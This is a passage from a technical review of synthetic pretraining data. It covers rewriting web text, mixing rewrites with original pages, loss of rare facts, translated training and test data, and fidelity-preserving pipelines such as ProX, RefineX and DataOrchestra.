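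In nearly all these experiments, rewritten text is only part of the training data, and original text seems to supply much of what rewriting removes. Nguyen and colleagues' three-billion-parameter student scored 0.317 when trained on rewrites alone, 0.362 on original text alone, 0.364 on equal amounts of both, and 0.375 on a mix with 60% original text.

Niklaus and colleagues found the same pattern, but its size depended on the format.

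| Format | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half original text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQ | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Much of the improvement came on tests of everyday language. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an ordinary scene, a model trained on tables alone scored 6.05 and one trained on the mixture scored 7.38. Niklaus and colleagues found that original text restores this ability but rewriting can't. Filtering for educational value seems to reduce it too. Models trained on pages that FineWeb's classifier had rated poorly scored 8.95 on HellaSwag, against 7.51 for those trained on highly rated pages, although they did much worse on average. Personal accounts of everyday events may teach a model things that tutorials leave out.

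Kang and colleagues tested how much original text to mix with rewrites. At large data budgets, student models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds raw web pages reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on raw pages alone. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was always below 50% and settled at about 30%, though this figure is approximate because the search tried no share between 20% and 50%. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60% to 80% rewritten text. The two groups measured different things, and a question-answering benchmark would probably favour a larger share of rewrites than a test of predicting natural text.

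To estimate what more training would bring, Kang and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss of a student with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

$$\hat{L}(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. It was lowest for a mixture with one third clean rewritten prose and highest for raw web pages alone. This counts against the strongest predictions of model collapse, that even a small share of generated text should limit a model in the long run. But the estimate extrapolates from student models of up to three billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues studied only one generation of training.

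Adding original text did not make up for poor fidelity in Yu and Xiong's experiments. Trained on rewrites alone, a 400-million-parameter student scored 0.202 with RePro and 0.187 with ReWire. Mixing in original text raised the scores to 0.217 and 0.201 but left the gap almost unchanged. The gap did shrink on language understanding, from 0.041 to 0.012. ReWire also differs from RePro in its generator, prompt and source pages, so fidelity may not be the only reason for the gap.

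Whether the student also reads the source document probably matters a great deal. DatologyAI summarised the same 10 billion tokens that made up the original half of its mixture, so its student still saw whatever the summaries left out and read a denser version of each page as well. Niklaus and colleagues took both halves from the same collection, so their students probably read many of the sources too.

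Yu and Xiong took most of their rewrites from pages that had failed the quality filter, and the student never saw the originals. If the generator dropped a fact from such a page, the student lost it. The same is true of most ReWire rewrites, since only 18.3% of those selected had a source that was also in the training text. This difference may explain why fidelity appears to matter in one set of experiments and not in the other, but no one has tested it directly by training two students on the same lossy summaries and only one of them on the full pages as well.

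Training only on rewrites can work if the sources are poor enough. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes German models with 2.7 billion parameters, one of which was trained only on rewrites of pages that a classifier had judged mediocre. An eight-billion-parameter generator rewrote them as textbooks, children's books or blog posts. The model matched others trained on better original pages. The rewrites were about 13% shorter than the sources. The developers think the generator mostly removed repetition and colloquial writing, but they don't report checking what it left out.

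### Rare facts, calibration and larger students

Standard tests mostly ask about things that many web pages mention, so they are a poor way to detect lost facts. Suppose a fact appears on $m$ pages and each rewrite keeps it with probability $s$. If the losses are independent, the chance that it survives somewhere is

$$1 - (1 - s)^m$$

If each summary keeps a third of a page's key points, a fact that appears on ten pages has a 98% chance of surviving in at least one summary, while a fact on a single page has a 33% chance. A student model trained on such summaries could match one trained on the full pages in every test of common knowledge but do far worse on questions about a village, a minor species or an obscure court case. The survival figures assume that each summary drops points independently. The real loss would be worse, because the models that write the summaries tend to drop the same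 kinds of detail.

Models also often need disproportionately more data to learn rare facts, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). Quality filters make the problem worse before any rewriting begins. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) reports that standard filters remove the little-read pages where rare facts are concentrated, and that its developers generated 220,000 records on such knowledge to compensate.

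Even with a generator trained for fidelity, 24% of the reformatted pages in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* lost at least a fifth of the names in the source. Neither Yu and Xiong nor Niklaus and colleagues checked whether their student models could recall facts that appeared on only one source page. The method in *AFCS* (2026) could make this check easier, because it extracts facts from the source before rewriting and then assigns generation attempts to each fact.

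The experiments don't measure calibration either. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Rewriting often turns "may" into "does", so a student trained on billions of rewritten tokens might become too sure of weak claims. Accuracy scores would not reveal this, because an overconfident student can pick the same answers as a careful one. Of the tests in these studies, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring calibration, but a model can avoid popular misconceptions and still be badly calibrated about new research.

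All the students were also small compared with the models that companies release. The table shows the largest student in each study and how the benefit changed with size.

| Study | Largest student | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Xiong | 2.8 billion parameters | Gain over original text shrank from 14.5% to 3.7% |
| Kang and colleagues | 3 billion | Larger students did best with a smaller share of rewrites |
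| Niklaus and colleagues | 6.2 billion | Gain roughly constant, at 4.7 to 5.2 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 7 billion | Gain grew from 1.0 to 2.5 points |
| *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* | 8 billion | Gain roughly constant, at 6.7 to 7.3 points |

These trends disagree, partly because the baselines and the amounts of training differ. One result suggests that lost information could matter more for larger students. In Yu and Xiong's comparison, training on WRAP's paraphrases instead of the original text improved the 400-million-parameter student but lowered the 2.8-billion-parameter student's score from 0.354 to 0.340. They attribute this to the paraphrases' limited variety and weaker preservation of the original text. A small student would forget most details that appear once in its training data, so it loses little when a generator drops them, but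 a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, trained on trillions of tokens, could have remembered more of them.

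## Do translated training data produce worse models?

Training on translated text can make a student model worse in three ways. The translations may contain wrong content, such as a changed date or a lost "not". They may be accurate but unnatural, so the student learns unnatural phrasing. They may also lack local knowledge, because English pages rarely mention what people in Norway or Indonesia take for granted. A better translator reduces the first two problems but can't add the missing local knowledge, which has to come from people who have it.

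Whether translated data produce a worse model also depends on what data would be used instead. Someone building a Danish model, for instance, may have to choose between translations of good English pages and whatever Danish pages a crawl has found.

### Translated good pages or ordinary native ones

Idahl and colleagues used MultiSynt/MT to compare translated with native training data. They trained models of about two billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, either translated from highly rated English web pages or taken from HPLT 2.0, an earlier release of the HPLT 3.0 web collection. They tested the models in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish on a broad set of tests, most of them multiple-choice, and averaged the scores across languages. The models trained on translations matched the native models' final score after about 28 billion tokens, and their own final score was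 about 15% higher.

The English pages were those that scored highest on a strict quality filter, and Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the better source text may account for the whole gain, so the result doesn't show that translation itself helps. A fairer test would filter the native pages just as strictly, but in many languages that would leave very little text. The researchers also trained each model only once and did not test the languages with the least text, where the corpus adds the most and translation is usually worst.

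*Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2025) also shows the importance of source quality. The Apple team investigated why models trained on two languages often do worse than models trained on one, using 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on about 210 billion tokens each. A model trained on equal parts ordinary English and French web pages scored 53.5% on six English tests of commonsense and general knowledge, compared with 56.3% for a model trained only on English.

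Seto and colleagues then gave both languages the same content by translating two English collections into French, one of educational pages and one of ordinary web pages. A student trained on educational pages in both languages came within about one point of a student trained on them in one language. When the team mixed both languages and page quality, English scores fell by about two points on average. The second language therefore did little harm as long as its text was equally good, although a gap of 2 to 2.5 points remained after only 31 billion tokens. Because all the French text was translated, we can't tell from this comparison whether translated French is as useful as native French of the same quality.

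### Learning to write like a translation

In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) trained small English models on text from FineTranslations that had been translated into English from 24 languages. To isolate the effect of language, each 125-million-parameter model was trained on translations from a single language. Training on English is practical because good tests of English written by English speakers already exist.

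Kunz measured perplexity (lower is better) on news articles and on web pages originally written in English. Kunz also used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, and counted how often the student assigned the correct sentence a higher probability. The table shows results for some of the students trained on one gigabyte of text.

| Language of the original pages | Perplexity on news | Perplexity on web pages | Correct on grammar |
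|---|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 11.75 | 15.25 | 75.4% |
| Swedish | 14.21 | 20.96 | 74.4% |
| Tamil | 14.09 | 25.19 | 73.5% |
| Maltese | 13.44 | 21.34 | 71.8% |
| Arabic | 13.53 | 23.53 | 70.9% |
| Javanese | 15.40 | 24.68 | 69.0% |

At this size, none of the students trained on translations matched the one trained on original English. With only 100 megabytes of text, the students' grammar scores hardly differed, probably because all of them were still poor at grammar.

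Perplexity was lower for languages that the translator, Gemma 3 27B, translated well. The correlation between its translation score and the student's perplexity was −0.86 on the general texts and −0.82 on web pages. Translation quality did not predict grammar scores, which were instead higher for languages whose sentence structure is closer to that of English (a correlation of 0.61). A student can apparently absorb the source language's sentence patterns even from translations that score well.

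The perplexity gap reflects both unnatural language and unfamiliar topics. The English student trained on pages from FineWeb, the same collection as the web test, whereas the other students trained on translated foreign web pages, which mention different people and places. The text translated from Telugu, for instance, contained about 45,700 names of people, compared with 24,700 in an equally large sample of English pages. Unfamiliar topics affect the grammar test less because the two sentences in each pair have almost the same words.

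Kunz also found that a student trained on translations from one language predicted translations from a similar language somewhat better than translations from a distant one. The correlation was weak, at about −0.25, but it suggests that translated English varies systematically with its source language. The students were tiny, however. Translating into English is also easier than translating out of it, so text translated into a smaller language is probably worse.

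Hugging Face's own tests of FineTranslations gave a more favourable result. According to InfoQ, models trained on the dataset's English text performed about as well as models trained on FineWeb. InfoQ gives no scores or model sizes, so the two results are hard to compare. Hugging Face may have mixed many source languages, which Kunz suggests as a way to make translated text more varied. It may also have used general benchmarks, on which small shifts in grammar hardly matter.

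Idahl and colleagues looked for unnatural language by having students continue 100 sentence openings in each of five languages. DeepSeek V3.1 compared each continuation with one from a student trained on native text. Students trained on the better translations, from the two versions of Tower+, won more often than those trained on translations from OPUS-MT. All the students trained on translations did at least as well as the one trained on native text.

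Human judges disagreed with the automatic judge. In a blind test with 482 judgements, they more often preferred the native student in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish. Norwegian Bokmål was the only language in which they more often preferred the student trained on translations. The test is small and its judgements are unevenly spread, with 243 in Swedish and 20 in Spanish, but the disagreement is a reason to distrust the automatic judge on this question. Language models that score translations sometimes favour literal wording, and DeepSeek may do the same when it judges continuations.

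*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) paired literal Swedish translations of English sentences with idiomatic alternatives written by people. Small Swedish and multilingual models often found the literal version more probable. They chose the idiomatic version more often when the English sentence was left out of the prompt, so some of the bias comes from seeing the source. But they still often preferred the literal version without it, and the experiment doesn't show where that remaining preference came from. Kunz's study of 24 languages cites this work and another Swedish study as evidence that tuning models on translated instructions weakens their preference for idiomatic language.

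### Knowledge that English pages don't contain

Fluent translations can leave out information that helps models on Norwegian tasks. Idahl and colleagues trained four student models that differed only in whether their Norwegian text was native or translated, and tested them throughout training. Both models trained on native text stayed ahead of both trained on translations at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. The average over 33 versions of Norwegian tasks also favoured native data. Late in training, however, the models trained on translations did better on Norwegian adaptations of two English-language tests, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

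Source quality can't explain the native students' lead here, because the translated pages came from the more strictly filtered collection. Norwegian idioms and local trivia are rare in English web pages. A translator may also translate an English idiom by its meaning, which produces good Norwegian but doesn't teach the student any Norwegian idioms.

Seto and colleagues found something similar with CMMLU, a Chinese exam that includes questions about Chinese culture. Students' scores on it depended more on where their training pages came from than on the language of those pages. The researchers took one Chinese and one English collection of educational pages, which developers had filtered in the same way, and translated each into the other language. A student trained on the Chinese pages, with half of them translated into English, scored about one point below a student trained on the Chinese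 originals alone, but above a student trained only on Chinese translations of the English pages.

Models that describe images have the same problem. *MELLA* (2025) uses "cultural grounding" to mean the ability to recognise and name a local food, building or festival instead of describing it vaguely. It reports that models trained without native cultural material named almost none of the expected local items. Models trained on captions from native web pages named several times as many. Transferring language skills from English improved fluency but not this recognition.

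### How much do translation errors matter?

There is less evidence on the effect of wrong content in pretraining data. Idahl and colleagues trained Swedish student models on the same English pages translated by three systems. People had rated the largest system's translations well above those of OPUS-MT, yet the students' benchmark scores were almost identical. The weaker translations evidently contained too few extra errors, or errors too unrelated to the questions, to affect these tests. Kunz found a strong link between translation quality and perplexity, but across a much wider range of quality, from Swedish to Northern Sámi, and the pages differed between languages as well as the translations.

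In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) added several billion tokens of sentence pairs to the end of the training of a mostly English model with 1.1 billion parameters. They then repeated the experiment after filtering out bad translations with CometKiwi, the quality estimation model, which removed about a quarter of the Chinese–English pairs and 71% of the Indonesian–English ones. The table shows the model's BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, with no examples in the prompt and with five.

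| Direction | No examples, all pairs | No examples, filtered | Five examples, all pairs | Five examples, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Indonesian | 35.9 | 36.2 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| Indonesian to English | 35.4 | 35.2 | 39.1 | 37.7 |
| English to Chinese | 9.6 | 24.2 | 32.6 | 32.3 |
| Chinese to English | 10.7 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 14.8 |

Filtering greatly improved translation from English to Chinese when the prompt contained no examples, but made almost no difference in the other cases. With five examples, the model trained on all the pairs translated into Chinese as well as the one trained on filtered pairs. The bad pairs therefore seem to have affected how the model responded to a prompt without examples more than its ability to translate. Qorib and colleagues conclude that language models are quite resilient to noisy data at this scale.

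Qorib and colleagues' result is a limited guide to translated pretraining text. The pairs came from existing collections, where sentences that don't match at all are a common fault, and not from a language model. The test measured only translation, so it could not show whether the student had learned false facts. They also trained each model only once, and the one trained on filtered pairs received slightly less data.

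### Translated instructions

Many instruction-tuning datasets in languages other than English are translated from English. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared native and translated examples in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The native examples came from Aya, a project in which volunteers wrote and edited requests and answers in their own languages. The translated ones were an equal number of Aya's English examples, run through Google Translate or Command R, a language model from Cohere. Chen and colleagues tuned eight models of up to 14 billion parameters on each set.

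Models tuned on native instructions usually did better than models tuned on translated ones on a Russian question-answering set and two Chinese exams, all originally written in those languages. They also did better on XQuAD, a translated test in which the model has to write out an answer from a passage. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 matched the expected answer exactly 36.5% of the time after tuning on native instructions, and 26.4% to 28.5% after tuning on translations. On translated maths problems and a translated version of MMLU, neither kind of data had a consistent advantage.

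Results on open-ended questions depended on the judge. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the same Qwen model scored 204 out of 250 on 50 translated questions after tuning on native data, compared with 140 to 153 after tuning on translations. With Command R+ as judge, the native models were slightly ahead, and only at larger model sizes. On questions written by native speakers, native data gave no advantage with either judge, which is odd if such questions are supposed to be the more sensitive test.

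Chen and colleagues also translated the native Chinese examples into English and back, to separate the effect of bad translation from that of missing content. This keeps the Chinese subject matter but adds translation errors and unnatural wording. The table gives accuracy on CMMLU.

| Model | Native | Round trip, Google | From English, Google | Round trip, Command R | From English, Command R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
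| Llama 2 7B | 32.7% | 32.2% | 31.2% | 31.6% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 48.7% | 48.4% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 72.3% | 70.5% | 67.6% | 68.9% | 68.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 78.2% | 77.4% | 75.8% | 77.5% | 76.2% |

On average, student models tuned on translations from English scored 2.5 points below those tuned on native data. A round trip, translating the native data into English and back, lowered scores by 1.1 points, which leaves 1.4 for the difference in content. One translation probably does less damage than the two in a round trip. Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge probably hurts more than translation defects. The table supports this only moderately, because most of the gap for Qwen 1.5 7B comes from the round trip when Command R is the translator and from content when Google is. Results were also mixed on the Russian test, for which there were only 423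 native training examples.

A low learning rate can also hide the difference. At a rate 100 times lower, which changes the model much less during tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 77.7% or 77.8% on CMMLU with all three kinds of data. The gap on XQuAD also vanished, but the native student lost three points.

In later work, *The Art of Asking* adapted translated prompts to the culture of each target language before generating the answers used to train a student model. Compared with translation alone, this raised scores by 5.4% on Global MMLU, a multilingual exam, and by 3.8% on INCLUDE, a test with regional content. The gain was 7% on Global MMLU's culturally sensitive questions and 2% on the rest. When human reviewers preferred the output of a student trained on a mixture of adapted and harder prompts to that of one trained on plain translations, they often cited grammar, fluency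 and creativity. Adaptation therefore seems to help with local knowledge and perhaps with language too, although a model wrote the adapted prompts and may misrepresent local culture.

### Does the better answer stay better?

Preference data raise a further problem, because they teach the student to favour the answer that raters preferred, and translated examples work only if that answer is still the better one in the new language. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) translated 150,000 English examples into Hebrew with its own 24-billion-parameter model and trained a Hebrew model on an even mix of the two languages.

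A common training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \quad r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_c$ the preferred answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $r$ measures how much more probable the student $\pi$ makes an answer than a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. Training raises the probability of $y_c$ relative to $y_r$, whatever the quality of the two texts. If translation reverses the order of quality in a pair, the student learns to prefer the worse answer. If this happens in a share $f$ of otherwise similar pairs, the reversed pairs cancel an equal number of correct ones, so about $1 - 2f$ of the training signal remains. With 10% reversed, that is 80%.

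Translation can damage both answers without changing their order. Let $q_c$ and $q_r$ be the quality of the two answers before translation, and $d_c$ and $d_r$ the quality that each loses. The order reverses when

$$d_c - d_r > q_c - q_r$$

Suppose a user asks for a short poem, and raters prefer an answer that rhymes to a duller one that doesn't. Translation may remove the rhyme, and with it the reason for the preference, so the duller poem may become the better one. The gap in quality is much larger to start with when one answer is correct and the other is plainly wrong.

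*Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving* (2024) checks whether preferred answers remain better than rejected ones after translation, using a method that trains a model on its own answers. In languages where the model is weak, the preferred answer is a translation of its English answer, and the rejected answer is one it wrote directly in that language. GPT-4 scored the translated answers lower than the English originals but well above the directly written ones, so the preferred answers were still better on average. These pairs are designed to have a wide quality gap, so they don't test close cases, where a reversal is most likely. Because the preferred answer in the weaker languages is always a translation, a student could also learn to favour translationese along with the better content.

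*M-RewardBench* (2024), a translated test for the models that score answers during training, checked whether people still preferred the same answers after translation. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish read requests, each with two answers in random order, and chose the better answer. After the researchers had filtered the translations, these choices largely agreed with the English labels. Most disagreements concerned safety examples, where annotators chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The researchers attributed these to annotator error and, after talking to the annotators, updated the labels to reflect what the examples test. The results suggest that filtered translations into these three languages largely preserve preferences, but they are weaker evidence about the unfiltered output of a large pipeline.

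Translation can also distort scores when a developer uses it to judge an answer. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) compares three ways of scoring answers in languages other than English, one of which translates them into English first. The researchers hypothesise that this approach gave weaker results in those languages because translation changed the meaning of answers and so produced wrong scores.

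One way to avoid the problem is to translate only the requests. In *CroCo* (2026), the student model writes several answers to each translated request in the target language, and a scoring model rates them. The rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average, which keeps the gap between the preferred and rejected answers moderate. Because the answers aren't translated, translation can't reverse their ranking. The requests still come from English-speaking users, so the student trains on what those users ask about.

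### When the test is a translation too

Many tests in languages other than English are themselves translations, and errors in them lower the scores of every model. Thellmann and colleagues estimated by how much, using translated versions of MMLU, GSM8K and ARC, a set of science questions. They recorded whether each of eight models answered a question correctly in English and in translation, then fitted

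$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma\big(\beta_T T + \beta_S S + \beta_{EN}\, y^{EN} + C\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model answers the translated question correctly, and $y^{EN}$ is 1 if it answers the English original correctly. $T$ is 1 if the translation contains a marked error, $S$ is 1 if the English question has a problem, and $C$ adjusts for the language, test and model. Including $y^{EN}$ keeps a question that is hard in any language from counting as a translation problem.

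Four language models marked errors in translated questions. Depending on which model did the marking, a question with at least one marked error was 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. Among questions that the answering model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. GPT-5.2 marked errors in 63% of cases, and by Thellmann and colleagues' rough calculation, these errors lower the overall score by about 4.3 points. In one French question, the answer option "Wrong", meant morally, became *Faux*, which means factually false.

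When Thellmann and colleagues predicted the eight models' scores without the translation errors, the scores rose by about 1 to 4.6 points but the ranking hardly changed. A translated test can therefore be useful for ranking models even if it underestimates all of them.

The drop may not be entirely due to the errors. A long or subtle question is harder to translate and harder to answer in a language the model knows less well, and controlling for the English result doesn't remove that difficulty. Chen and colleagues ran the same models on a machine translation of MMLU and on a professional human translation, and the scores never differed by more than 1.2 points. If machine errors lowered scores by four points, the models should have scored clearly higher on the human version. The human translators may have made errors too, though, and the tests covered only Spanish and Chinese, which machines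 translate well.

A stable ranking among existing models also doesn't mean that a translated test can fairly compare a student trained on translations with one trained on native text. Suppose a translator always translates "printer driver" into German as *Fahrer*, a person who drives, instead of *Treiber*. If the same translator produced the test, its questions about printer drivers will use *Fahrer* too, and a student trained on the translator's output will answer them easily. A student trained on native German may be confused by the word and score lower, although it would understand a real user better.

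Tests and training text can also share topics. Idahl and colleagues used embeddings to find the documents in both of their collections that were closest to the test questions. For most tests, more of the nearest documents came from the translated collection than the native one. They don't treat this as proof that the overlap caused the higher scores, but the finding fits the Norwegian results, where models trained on translated data did well on adapted English tests and badly on idioms.

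Multiple-choice tests miss unnatural language because the student model never has to write anything. This is probably why Swedish student models trained on three translations of very different quality got the same scores. Comparing the text the models wrote ranked the translation systems in roughly the same order as people had.

*CulturALL* (2026) contains questions set in the everyday life of particular cultures. Models usually do better in English, but when the researchers translated these questions into English, accuracy was 36.4%, about eight points lower than in the original languages. They suspect that translation removes some of the cultural context the questions depend on.

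## How can a pipeline keep more of the source?

A developer who wants training text to stay close to its source can restrict what the generator writes, train the student on the source as well, or repair or discard faulty output. All of these require computing or human work, and some also lose good text.

### Stricter prompts

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. *KItCAT* (2026) reprints a paraphrasing prompt that forbids additions and omissions, requires the model to keep every specific detail, and sets the output length at about that of the input. The length rule avoids the conflict in NVIDIA's Distill prompt, which requires the model to condense the text while keeping nearly everything.

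Generators don't reliably follow instructions to only delete text. In *RefineX*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) told the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to clean web pages this way. For every 1,000 tokens, it still added between 5.5 and 19.3 words that weren't in the source, depending on the quality of the page. Some of these may be corrected spellings, but those also break the rule.

Rewarding fidelity during the generator's training, as RePro does, works better than only asking for it in the prompt. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, a 400-million-parameter student trained repeatedly on 0.8 billion tokens of web text until it stopped improving, and averaged 0.468 on nine tests. A student trained on 48 billion tokens of web text without repetition reached 0.512. Adding rewrites from a fully trained generator to the 0.8 billion tokens gave 0.503. Without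 the faithfulness reward, the score was 0.485, the same as with an untrained generator that only had the prompt. The judge that supplied this reward for reformatted text was small, with 1.7 billion parameters and 10,000 labelled training examples. For paraphrases, however, the reward also covered length and layout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preserving meaning.

### Rewriting long texts in linked pieces

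Generators lose more from long inputs, but cutting a page into pieces separates pronouns from their nouns. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, describe a compromise in *Kimi K2* (2025). They split a text into pieces of 256 tokens and rewrite them in order, giving the generator its earlier output as context. In the simplest version, with $x_i$ for the $i$th piece and $x'_i$ for its rewrite,

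$$x'_i = G(p, x_i, x'_{i-1})$$

The pipeline then joins the pieces into one passage. If the second piece begins "It was known as the Dardanelles Campaign", the generator can work out what "it" is from the first. But if a footnote at the end excludes one country from every figure above it, the generator still sees the footnote only after it has processed the figures. A mistake can also spread, because a name that the generator gets wrong in one piece becomes context for the next. The developer also can't process a document's pieces in parallel, because each piece has to wait for the one before it.

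The Kimi team then compares each rewritten passage with its source for "semantic alignment", but its description of the check includes no threshold or rejection rate. If the comparison relies on similarity scores, it could easily miss a changed date.

### Deleting instead of rewriting

A model has little chance to invent content if it cannot write freely. ProX, the system described in *Programming Every Example* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), works this way. A small model reads a page and writes a short program, which ordinary software runs on the text. The first stage keeps or drops the whole document. In the second stage, the program can delete numbered lines, replace one string with another, or leave the passage unchanged.

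ProX is fast because its programs are short. It processed 60 billion tokens in about 192 hours on an A100 GPU, or 3.2 hours per billion tokens. Yu and Xiong's one-billion-parameter generator needed 9.7 hours per billion tokens on a faster chip. A 750-million-parameter model averaged 42.1% on ten tests after training on raw web pages, 43.5% when ProX had only dropped documents, and 44.6% when ProX had also edited the remaining ones.

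But ProX kept only 23% to 29% of the tokens, depending on the size of the editing model. Most of the loss probably happens in the first stage, which drops documents. When Zhou and colleagues applied ProX to a maths collection of about 15 billion tokens, 5.5 billion remained after that stage and 4.7 billion after editing. The editing model that kept the least text produced students about as good as the others did, so test scores are a poor way to detect this loss.

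Replacing strings leaves a small opening for new text. Bi and colleagues counted up to 0.32 new words per 1,000 tokens in ProX's edits, and they closed the opening in RefineX by allowing only deletions. They reasoned that a large model is better at cleaning a page than at writing a program to clean it, so they split the work into steps:

1. Qwen2.5 writes a cleaned version of each page.
2. An algorithm finds the smallest set of insertions, replacements and deletions that turns the original into the cleaned version.
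3. The pipeline discards the insertions and replacements, and converts the deletions into a program.
4. A 600-million-parameter model learns from two million such programs to write its own.

The large model's part of this work took about 12,480 GPU hours for five million pages, but the developer has to run it only once. RefineX added no new words. On raw web pages, it raised a student model's average score from 41.6% to 42.9%, while ProX's edits raised it to 42.4%.

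Deletion can still damage a text. Among pages that a quality model had rated 4 out of 5, RefineX raised the rating for 12.7% and lowered it for 4.9%. Cutting the word "no" from "the drug had no effect in children" reverses the claim. Deletion also can't repair a broken table or a garbled sentence.

### Choosing a treatment for each passage

Some pages need rewriting and others only need a few lines removed. In *DataOrchestra*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to choose how to treat each passage of up to 1,024 tokens. The model can drop the passage, leave it unchanged, or send it for cleaning, which may involve deleting lines, repairing the text or expanding it. It writes a specific instruction for each repair or expansion, for example naming the table to fix.

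Huang and colleagues built the training examples by trying out plans. After each rewrite, a much larger model checked for lost information and invented facts. If it found any, it wrote a corrected instruction and the generator tried again, up to five times. When a step kept failing, they removed it from the plan. They ran these checks only while preparing the training examples, so the finished pipeline doesn't spend compute on them for every passage.

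The table gives the average score of a 500-million-parameter student on 11 tests and the computing each pipeline used, in units of $10^{18}$ calculations. None of these students' training data had extra original text mixed in.

| Treatment of the web pages | Student's score | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.63 | 0 |
| Drop worthless passages, delete lines | 39.09 | 97 |
| The same, then repair every passage | 38.22 | 572 |
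| The same, then repair and expand every passage | 39.59 | 1,236 |
| Drop worthless passages, rewrite the rest in one step | 38.58 | 824 |
| Choose for each passage | 39.99 | 782 |

Repairing every passage used almost six times as much computing as deleting lines and produced a worse student model. Choosing a treatment for each passage worked best, partly because it left good text alone. About 35% of passages were dropped or kept unchanged.

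Huang and colleagues also had a large model compare passages before and after processing in 700,000 documents. It found lost information and factual errors far less often in DataOrchestra's output than in that of RePro or ReWire. Qwen3 235B both wrote the plans and checked the rewrites during training, so the method had an advantage if the same model also judged this comparison. DataOrchestra's expansion step adds knowledge on purpose, so the method limits unsupported additions more than it prevents them.

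*ReScraper* (2026) describes a system in which only one of the operations writes new text. Its rewrites had an average BERTScore of 0.89 against the source, compared with 0.75 for the paraphrases in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, although the two systems processed different pages.

### Several rewrites beside the original

Training a student on the source as well as the rewrites gives it a chance to learn what the rewrites left out. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested how many rewrites are worth adding. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each of 164,000 web documents (200 million tokens in total) up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. They trained 300-million-parameter students on a mixture of originals and rewrites, and measured how well the students predicted unseen web pages.

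The students improved as the number of rewrites grew, but the gains levelled off at around 32. By then, the loss had fallen from 3.55 to 3.41. Kim and colleagues estimate that a student without rewrites would need 1.48 times as much original text to do as well. The rewrites required generating about 3.7 billion tokens, or almost 19 for every original one.

The rewrites averaged 708 tokens and the sources 1,243, so each rewrite probably left out a lot. More rewrites of the same source can recover some of the missing detail, but only the original is certain to contain all of it.

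Arrangement also matters. Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document, with the original at the end, raised the estimate from 1.48 to 1.64. Kim and colleagues suspect that the student learns more from reconstructing a detailed page from vaguer versions than from the reverse. Another method, which reached 1.80, kept the original intact and inserted generated reasoning between its parts to explain how each follows from the one before. This method loses nothing from the source, but the inserted reasoning can still be wrong.

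Kim and colleagues measured prediction, not memory for facts. The Kimi team tested memory for facts with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, after training an early version of its model on Wikipedia text in three ways. The model answered 23.8% of questions correctly after training on the original text ten times, 27.4% after training on one rewrite ten times, and 28.9% after training on ten different rewrites once each. The rewrites must have preserved many of the facts, or the model would have scored lower with them than with the source. The first rewrite gave about 70% of the gain, and the team rewrote each of its collections at most twice.

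Keeping old rewrites alongside new ones also helps. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, discarding the earlier versions at each round lowered the student's score from 0.503 to 0.493.

### Translating only what needs it

A good translation of a programming question leaves the code unchanged. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA translated 200,000 English instruction examples into Hindi with Llama 3.1 405B. Like the Welsh pipeline's prompt, the team's prompt told the model to preserve code and similar content. It also told the model to skip examples that translation would spoil. The model translated each request or answer as a whole to keep its sentences consistent. The prompt also said to keep the content of tables and lists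 as it was, which could leave a list of cooking tips in English in the middle of a Hindi answer.

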